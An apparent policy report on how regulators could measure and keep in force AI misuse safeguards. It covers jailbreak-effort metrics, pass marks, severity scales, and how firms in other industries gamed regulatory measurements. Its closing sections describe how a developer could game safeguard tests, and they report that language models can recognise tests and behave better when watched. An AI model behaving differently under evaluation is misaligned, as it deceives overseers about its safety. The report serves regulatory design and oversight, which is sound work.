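Measuring how long skilled testers take to break a safeguard accounts better for attackers who learn, because the testers learn too. AISI compared two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On biological misuse, its experts broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the other model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort.

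By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A regulator that demanded "no universal jailbreaks" would have had to withdraw all of those systems, so a practical pass mark has to be based on how much effort a jailbreak takes. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release produced no universal jailbreak, which suggests that the best safeguards were considerably stronger by 2026.

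The results vary greatly between models and between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at AISI, Davies says his team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. A figure for biology therefore doesn't measure the safeguards against hacking, so the regulator needs a separate test for each safeguard it cares about.

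A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak either. In a public competition that AISI helped run, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI and Davies attribute most of the improvement to the work companies put into their defences, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be at least as well protected as the last.

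Davies calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the time depends partly on luck. If experts have the same chance of success every hour, a single search that took seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 140 hours, at 90 percent confidence. Several teams should therefore search separately before a regulator relies on the measured time.

The 3/n rule applies when a search finds nothing. Under the same simple assumption, 3,000 hours of searching without finding a jailbreak support an average of at least 1,000 hours per discovery. That is strong protection against one person, but 10,000 users who each spend an hour trying could still find about ten jailbreaks.

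Attackers also improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If testers break a safeguard in 20 hours this year after needing 40 last year, the safeguard may have weakened or the testers may have got better. Having the same team attack last year's version again would help tell the two apart.

### China's pass marks for chatbots

China already sets numerical pass marks for public AI services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, supports the official registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. It contains three main tests of a model's answers:

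- Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, both when people check them and when software does.
- Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- Testers ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

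A service that misses any of these marks doesn't comply. Under the standard, providers are also supposed to update the question banks every month and a library of forbidden keywords every week, and they need a system for reassessing the model after important updates.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea that regulators elsewhere could copy. Without it, a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything. Such a limit would also have covered the extra blocking caused by Fable 5's new classifier.

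The tests are less precise than the percentages suggest. With 300 questions, a service with a long-run refusal rate of exactly 95 percent fails by chance more than four times in ten, and one with a rate of 93 percent passes about one time in ten. With a larger sample, the 93 percent service would pass less often.

The 90 percent average is a more serious weakness. The question bank can have as few as 50 questions on some of the 31 risks, so a draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 on such a risk. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Saparning's rule that the lowest score decides would catch this, but it would need far more questions. To support a 1 percent failure rate for each risk, a model would have to answer 300 questions per risk, or 9,300 in total, with no bad answers.

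A pass mark that tolerates 100 bad answers in 1,000 may be acceptable for insults or false advertising, but would be useless for nerve agents. The standard wasn't really designed for such dangers, and its list has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main concern as content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing out new models.

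### From testing time to expected harm

Whether seven hours of protection is enough depends on what an attacker gains afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use testing time to estimate harm. The attacker in its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who needs many answers from the model over weeks or months.

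Testers receive a set of harmful requests and try to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give, and plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. This plot is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak, because some jailbreaks work for only a few requests. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds to the time spent the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban. It leaves the account open because a real ban would interrupt the search.

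The next step is to work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the number of days spent getting past the safeguards. p_pre is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. If a novice needs 60 answers and asks for two a day, getting them from the unprotected model takes 30 days. If each answer also takes two days of jailbreaking, the novice needs 150 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up first.

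The yearly risk is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its model. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and 1 percent succeed without the model, 6 percent with the unprotected model and 1.5 percent with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded model adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, and the unprotected model would add 0.5. If the regulator's limit is 0.1, the safeguards keep the model within it, and losing them would put it well over.

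This gives the regulator a reason for choosing one pass mark over another. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* aims to do the same by setting thresholds on measurements of safeguards. But most of the inputs are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain numbers, and a developer could choose guesses that keep it under the limit. The regulator should set the estimates of attempts and harm itself and let the developer's test results change only the safeguard part of the calculation.

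Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm. It works much better against the risk of biological weapons than of cyberattacks, because building a biological weapon would probably take many questions over a long time, while a single answer can contain working code for a cyberattack.

### Repairing a safeguard in time

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer doesn't release a model if the estimated risk is above the limit. After release, testers keep attacking the model and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the forecast risk starts to rise above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

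Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices still need time to complete their projects. If attackers could cause a disaster within days, a month would be much too long. They assume that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic.

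Individual jailbreaks need faster fixes, and the hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered ones. To measure how well this works when testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of each one and gives them to different testers. A regulator could use the same technique to check that a fix covers more than the exact wording reported.

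Repair time can be misleading because it depends on when counting starts. If a jailbreak circulates for 30 days before the developer notices it and fixes it in one, attackers have had 31 days to use it, but the developer can report a one-day repair. Measured this way, a developer's repair time doesn't get worse if it searches less hard for jailbreaks. The regulator should count from the earliest date on which anyone can show that the jailbreak was in use, and should pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

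The safety case is weakest on whether the safeguards will stay in place, which matters most for upkeep. Its evidence is that the developer has promised procedures and that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But the developer may save money by weakening them itself, so a regulator would want continuing evidence that they are still in place, such as coverage records the developer can't alter.

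### How severe a jailbreak is

A regulator also needs to decide which jailbreaks count as a lapse, since almost every model has some. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the results:

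- capability gain, meaning how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many different attacks it helps with;
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, meaning how easily attackers can get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Mitchell (2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting the model to explain a harmless database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

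Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, to show that the severity of the same model behavior can change over time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, attackers would have gained a great deal, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. Finding it today is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

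This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it could undermine a permission. If developers compare jailbreaks of their models with what other models can do, one company that releases a powerful model with poor safeguards lowers the measured severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. Standards could then fall without any developer changing its own filter. A regulator could limit this by publishing the list of tools for comparison and updating it on fixed dates, after checking whether attackers can obtain each tool.

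Ratings can also rise. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. A regulator that accepted a slow repair because of the low rating would need to shorten the deadline the same day.

Amazon's demonstration with Fable 5 would probably have rated low on this scale, given Anthropic's tests of less capable models. But Anthropic drafted the scale and has an interest in how such cases are rated, so someone else should score them if a permission depends on the result.

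### Connecting the indicators to a safety case

A safety case can bring these measurements together. Buhl and colleagues say reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it isn't. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence, and a long one describing a filter that no longer works would do so.

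Engineers of self-driving vehicles try to prevent this with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) quotes the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for such vehicles, under which an indicator "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to deal with the problem or change the argument.

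Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give an earlier warning, such as a car's emergency systems switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators are essential for a filter against biological weapons, because a confirmed attack would reveal the filter's failure too late.

An upkeep condition for such a filter might look like this, with made-up thresholds:

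| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Result that breaks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The filter screens all traffic | Share of requests screened on each route | Below 99.9% on any route |
| It stops known kinds of attack | 3,000 secret trial attacks | More than 3 get through |
| New jailbreaks are hard to find | Time that expert teams need to find a universal jailbreak | Less than 100 hours |
| The developer repairs faults quickly | Time from first known use of a serious jailbreak to a tested fix | More than 3 days |
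| The developer retests after changes | Test records for each new version | Any version released without a test |

One failed claim needn't lead to full suspension. A missing test record might only require a retest, while a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy could justify restricting access the same day.

It is less clear how much a long run of good results should count in the developer's favor. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a breach counts directly against a claim, whereas months without one usually affect confidence only when experts carry out a periodic review. A year without a detected breach may mean that an AI filter worked, that nobody skilled attacked it, or that the developer missed the attacks that succeeded. Blocked attacks by capable testers are much better evidence, and the regulator should restart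 the count of them whenever the developer changes the model or the filter.

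## How firms in other industries have gamed what regulators measure

A pass mark gives a developer a reason to raise its score even if its safeguard doesn't improve. Regulators in other industries have relied on measured limits for decades, and researchers have checked some of the official figures against measurements the firms didn't control. Four patterns appear in their results and in one industrial disaster: polluters clean up on days when somebody is measuring, carmakers sell cars that do better in the test than on the road, banks understate the risks they report, and refinery managers track a number that is easy to count but has little to do with the risk of an explosion.

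### Cleaner air on measuring days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. Many of its monitoring sites collect the particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to analyse. To save money, the agency lets hundreds of these sites measure on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before each year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that measured it one day in six. Pollution was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. There was no such gap near sites that measured every day. The gap also disappeared near 490 of the one-day-in-six sites after they closed, so the weather or some other six-day cycle is unlikely to explain it.

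The gap averaged only 1.6 percent, but it opened mainly when a county was in danger of breaking the limit. If a county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, the gap was more than 7 percent. Suppose a county has 15.5 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7 percent less, about 14.4, on monitored ones. Its official average is 14.4, which is within the limit, even though its true average is 15.3.

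The EPA penalizes counties for dirty air, not individual factories, so Zou looked at what local governments were doing. Many issue public warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Governments were about 10 percent more likely to issue these warnings on monitoring days. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings can't explain most of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which run at about 60 percent of capacity and can move work to another day. A coal power station that runs around the clock can't do that cheaply. Zou didn't observe any factory changing its schedule, so the factories' role is an inference.

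Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance, although Zou still found some gaming at the sites far from a daily monitor. Daily measurement costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, and the EPA was saving about $12 million a year by measuring less often. Measuring on random dates would cost less than measuring daily, but technicians and laboratories need notice, and local officials who learn the dates could pass them on.

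The agency has been moving towards more frequent and continuous measurement, though Zou calculated that at the current pace the switch for the finest particles would take until 2035. Continuous monitors can also be shut down at strategic times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for such shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

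### Software that recognised the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test, so the company didn't need to know when one would take place. In the American test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed series of speeds. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the speed keeps changing but the steering wheel doesn't move, the car is probably in a laboratory.

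Volkswagen admitted equipping nearly half a million American cars with software that detected emissions tests (Yacobucci 2015, a briefing for Congress). During a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the controls did less, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Daily monitoring closed the gap in air quality, but the EPA could have repeated its laboratory test on these cars every day and got the same passing result, because they did meet the standard in the laboratory.

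In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, published road-test results that raised questions about the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA and California's air regulator then demanded an explanation and refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until they got one. Volkswagen needed that certification to sell the new models, and withholding it led the company to admit the deception in September 2015, more than six years after the first of the affected cars went on sale.

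Later that month the EPA told carmakers that it would add checks for such software to its own confirmatory tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The EU has since added a test on public roads that uses instruments attached to the exhaust. Road tests give the software fewer signs that the car is being tested, because the driver turns the steering wheel and the speeds vary.

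### Cars prepared for the test

A carmaker can also do well in a test without hidden software. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars, 130 grams per kilometre, which it phased in from 2012 to 2015. Reynaert and Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculate that a company whose cars stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have paid fines of about €1,280 per car. Every company met the full target by 2014.

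The official figures came from a laboratory test of fuel consumption, which determines carbon dioxide emissions. Reynaert and Sallee compared them with a Dutch fuel-card company's records of how much fuel 266,000 drivers bought and how far they drove. At the start of the period, cars used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than in the test. Models released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in the laboratory figures since the policy began was false.

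Most of these drivers had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people. But that would explain the rise only if their habits also got worse each year. The gap grew for all ten of the most common brands. It still grew after adjustments for model, fuel type, distance driven and time of year, and it rose by 34 percentage points in the version of the analysis that adjusted for the car's age.

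Press and industry accounts describe carmakers lowering the fuel consumption measured in official tests by removing optional equipment to make the test car lighter, taping over the gaps between body panels, taking off the side mirrors and over-inflating the tyres. Carmakers could also tune an engine to the exact speeds in the test. The European procedure didn't expressly forbid them to modify the test car, and they paid the laboratories that tested it. Much of this was probably legal, so a rule against cheating software wouldn't have stopped it.

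In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained overall when carmakers gamed an emissions limit, even if the false fuel figures fooled them completely. Gaming spared carmakers the cost of real compliance, and lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate figures. The people harmed by the extra emissions lost out. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to complain when a firm games a rule that mainly protects other people.

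The EU replaced the laboratory test with a more demanding one from 2017, and new cars now carry a meter that records how much fuel they actually use. The European Commission found from the meter data that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still used about a fifth more fuel than their official ratings, down from 55 percent. Officials also no longer have to depend on a fuel-card company for this data.

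### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A bank needed less capital if its estimate was lower. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and they did so in stages.

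Because of those stages, a firm might borrow from two banks when only one had an approved model for that kind of loan. Both banks had to estimate the firm's chance of default, but a low estimate reduced the required capital only for the bank with the approved model. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected how much capital the bank had to hold.

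Banks underestimated default risk when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. They reported an average risk of about 1.8 percent for those loans, but 2.6 percent defaulted. For loans where the estimates had no effect on capital, the same group of banks overestimated the risk, reporting 2.6 percent when only 2.2 percent defaulted.

The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under Basel II's formula, a small reduction in estimated risk lowered required capital most for borrowers who already looked safe. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, the banks needed €1.90 of capital instead of €6.10. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7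 billion, or 76 percent more capital, for the unsecured part of these loans.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew their models understated the risk, although Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans. The underestimates could also have arisen unintentionally. If several banks compete for a customer, the bank whose model gives the lowest estimate of that customer's risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. A bank could then collect borrowers whose risk its model underestimates without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, but whether or not the banks knew, they had too little capital for the risks they were taking.

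Supervisors had good reasons for missing this. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, often with too few defaults to prove that any single model was wrong, and they couldn't see the interest rates. The bias also came in with new loans, not through sudden cuts to the estimates for existing customers, which would have attracted attention. Behn and colleagues could detect it because the German central bank keeps a register of large loans from all banks, which let them compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower.

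The later Basel III rules set minimum values for the estimates and restrict how banks calculate them. Once fully in force, they will also prevent a bank that uses its own models from reducing its total capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's own models give €50 million, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million. This limit is crude, because a bank whose loans really are that safe must also hold the extra capital, but it caps what banks can gain from optimistic estimates without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong. The European Central Bank also began a review in 2017 that included more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models.

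Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors wrote the models themselves. They cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Banks would look for borrowers who are riskier than the official model predicts, which would make the model less accurate.

### Counting the wrong accidents

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its processes were safe.

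Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and burns, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and reminders. Preventing an explosion depends instead on things like working alarms, sound pipes and operators who know how high the liquid in a tower should be. Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10, while neglected alarms raise the chance of an explosion from one in 100 years to one in 50. Its safety record would look twice as good, and in most years there would be no explosion to reveal the higher risk.

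The BP case comes from an investigation, so it has no measured gap comparable to Zou's 1.6 percent. It also needn't involve dishonesty, because BP's injury figures could be accurate and still leave its managers overconfident. California's counts of takeovers in self-driving cars had a similar fault. American nuclear officials thought well of the Davis-Besse plant until workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in its reactor lid.

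Like BP, regulators had relied on injury rates. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, criticized the federal workplace safety agency for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery with few injuries and badly maintained equipment was unlikely to be inspected. In 2007 the agency began inspecting refineries specifically for the danger of major accidents. The Baker panel recommended that BP track early signs of trouble as well as past accidents, and in 2010 the American oil industry adopted a standard for counting leaks of dangerous materials and other warning signs.

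Leaks are a much better indicator because explosions often start with a leak, and leaks happen often enough to count. A company could still game the measure somewhat by classifying a serious leak as a minor one. But repairing pipes to reduce leaks also makes an explosion less likely, unlike handing out more gloves.

### A second measurement

The satellite, the fuel cards and the German loan register all existed for other purposes, and researchers happened to find a use for them. A regulator designing a permission can instead arrange a second measurement from the start, using a different method and people whom the permission holder doesn't direct.

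A difference between the two measurements doesn't prove gaming. European cars used more fuel on the road than in the test even before the EU set its limit, partly because people don't drive the way a laboratory test does. The sign that carmakers were gaming the test was how quickly the difference grew once money depended on the official figure. The regulator therefore needs to start the second measurement before the rule takes effect, or it won't know how much of the difference already existed.

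If the regulator attaches the same penalty to the second measurement as to the first, firms will have the same reason to game both. The German banks' estimates were not too low when they had no effect on capital. The regulator might instead treat a growing difference between the two measurements as grounds for a closer inspection, and impose a penalty only for what the inspectors find. Firms would still have some reason to influence the second measurement, but less than if a bad result led directly to losing the permission.

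### Measured rules that did some good

Gaming didn't cancel out all the benefits of these rules. When an air-monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have taken measurements and hardly changed on other days. Polluters had therefore been making real cuts on those days, not just moving the pollution to other days. Earlier studies that Zou cites also found that the air improved near monitors that had recorded violations. Such improvements can be very local, so people who live far from a monitor may not benefit much.

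Cars did become more efficient on the road under the European emissions limit. In Dutch fuel-card records, fuel consumption fell about 9 percent, from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for models released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014. The records alone can't show how much of this the limit caused, but an earlier study by Reynaert found that carmakers had responded to it with both better technology and gaming. If about 65 percent of the laboratory improvement was false, officials who trusted the laboratory results would have believed that the policy had saved nearly three times as much fuel as it had.

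## How an AI developer could pass the test while its safeguard weakens

An AI developer could do most of what the carmakers and banks did, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. The evidence so far comes mainly from AI leaderboards, simulated cheating and changes that developers announced themselves. None of it shows a developer secretly weakening a safeguard to fool a regulator, but few developers have faced a test where failing could mean losing a permission.

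| Method | What an outsider sees | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the filter to known attacks | A nearly perfect score | New attacks of the same kinds |
| Submitting the best of several versions | One good result | A record of every version tested, and a retest of the chosen one |
| Serving something other than what inspectors tested | Normal-looking answers | The same attacks, sent from ordinary customer accounts |
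| Passing with a very strict filter, then loosening it | Fewer refusals | Both kinds of error, measured again after each change |
| Narrowing what counts as a jailbreak | Fewer reported jailbreaks | Outside scoring of every report under a fixed definition |
| Moving risky use outside the permission | A clean record for the public product | A list of all versions and users, compared with total computing use |

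### Fitting the filter to known attacks

Developers should train their filters on known attacks, since that is how they repair jailbreaks. This becomes a problem when a regulator treats a good score on those attacks as evidence that the filter will stop new ones.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model gains from training on the kind of questions a test uses. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons on a related test, in which a language model picks the better answer. The version trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but it did little better on other tasks.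 The test doesn't measure safety, but a filter trained on inspectors' favourite attacks could similarly get better at blocking those attacks while improving little against others.

Suppose a developer's current filter blocks 99.8 percent of last year's attacks and 96 percent of new ones. Last year's filter, which was trained on neither set, can show whether the new attacks are harder. If it blocks 96 percent of both sets, they are equally hard, and the developer has tuned the current filter to the old test without improving its protection against new attacks.

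### Submitting the best of several versions

Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

They submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

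The same trick would work on a safeguard test. A chatbot that refuses 93 percent of dangerous questions overall has about a one-in-ten chance of passing China's test, which requires 95 percent. If a developer could submit ten copies of it, each facing a different set of questions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 65 percent. With 27 copies, it would be 94 percent.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A regulator could also retest the winning version on new questions. In the ten-copy example, retesting would cut a weak chatbot's chance of passing from 65 percent to about 6.5 percent. Developers need to compare versions while building a model, so a regulator has no reason to forbid private testing as long as developers can't choose which official result counts.

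### Serving something other than what inspectors tested

A company can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or compressed model while charging for the advertised one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated such swaps in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* to see whether customers could detect them, but they didn't catch any company doing it.

Most of the tested checks worked badly. Software trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Compression hardly changed benchmark scores. One model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8 percent after. A statistical comparison of the answers became almost useless when only a fifth of them came from the substitute model. A company that recognised the test questions could also use the approved model to answer them, much as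 Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory emissions tests.

Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that needs only the text of the answers. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the check detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged services that used no substitute no more than about 7 percent of the time. An inspector could use these results to decide where to look, but they are not reliable enough to justify revoking a permission.

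The strongest software evidence Cai and colleagues found was the probability a model gives to each word it produces. The tester needs a reference copy of the model to use this evidence, and the company has to reveal the probabilities. Customers can't get a copy of a secret model, but a regulator could require the developer to deposit one. Small differences in the probabilities still wouldn't prove a swap, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware and software.

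A weakened filter should be easier to detect than a substitute model, because inspectors can count the attacks it misses. Suppose the approved filter lets through one attack in 1,000, and the developer secretly sends a fifth of its traffic through a cheaper filter that lets through 100 in 1,000. Inspectors who sent 1,000 attacks from ordinary accounts would see about 21 succeed instead of one. This test works only if the developer can't recognise the inspectors' accounts or their attacks.

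### Passing with a strict filter, then loosening it

If a test counts only blocked attacks, a developer can pass by refusing nearly every question about biology. Customers will complain, and the developer can loosen the filter once it has permission to deploy.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that loosened Claude Fable 5's strict biology safeguards. In the company's own testing, the update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. It then retrained the classifier and tested whether it still caught harmful content. Questions that Anthropic thinks could be used for both good and harm, including some in virology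 and toxicology, still went to another model.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly flag 60 percent fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. In June, officials had forced Fable 5 offline over a bypass that was mainly useful for finding vulnerabilities.

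These changes show why a regulator needs to measure both the attacks a filter misses and the harmless requests it blocks. They aren't evidence of gaming, because Anthropic announced them openly and the original filters did block a lot of harmless work. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 percent of trial attacks and 10 percent of harmless requests when it wins approval, and later blocks only 2 percent of harmless requests. Customers would notice the same improvement whether or not the filter had become worse at stopping attacks. If it still stops 99.9 percent of them, the developer has built a better classifier. If it stops 98 percent, the developer has probably just loosened it, and 20 times as many attacks succeed.

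Permitting searches for vulnerabilities is a different kind of change because it alters what the filter is supposed to block. Under an upkeep condition, the developer should need the regulator's agreement before making that change.

Outsiders are quick to notice when a filter gets stricter, but they may miss it when one gets looser, because coding scores don't fall and customers have nothing to complain about. After Fable 5 returned in July, BridgeMind reran its coding tests and reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, which it blamed on the new, stricter filter. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

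### Narrowing what counts as a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. These claims differ because, on Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack could still rate below critical, for instance if other tools offer nearly as much help. The new wording may just reflect the new scale, and severity is arguably more useful to report. But readers can't tell from the two statements whether the safeguards held up equally well.

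Researchers and developers also disagree over individual cases. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its protections and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that he had talked the model out of some refusals without defeating the separate classifiers, that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only public information.

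Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging whether its own safeguard had failed. It has promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks, but it would also decide which ones are significant. A regulator could require developers to send every jailbreak report to an outside body, including those they reject. If a developer changes its definition of a jailbreak, it should also recount the previous year's cases. If that year's total falls from 12 to three, the recount would show that the drop came from the new definition rather than better protection.

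### Moving risky use outside the permission

If a permission covers only the public chatbot, a developer can improve the chatbot's record by moving its riskiest uses to a partner programme or to the developer's own staff. The chatbot then gives fewer dangerous answers, but the total number across all uses may not fall.

An inspector therefore needs a list of every version in use and who can access each one. Computing records can help show whether the list is complete. If a developer's listed training and services account for 70 percent of the computing it used, the inspector should ask about the other 30 percent. *Certified Safe* calls for more research on tracking computing use, though mainly to detect undeclared models.

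An inspector can also lose access to records for good reasons. Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps business customers' data on cloud storage they control, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Companies with confidential data need this, and Anthropic says the new system will still be very good at preventing misuse. But an inspector who samples the developer's stored conversations would see nothing from these customers. The regulator would need test accounts with the same privacy settings.

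### When the model recognises the test

An honest developer can also submit a misleading result. Since 2025, developers and independent researchers have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that the conversation is probably a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they recognised one. The rates vary a lot between models and with how artificial the test looks.

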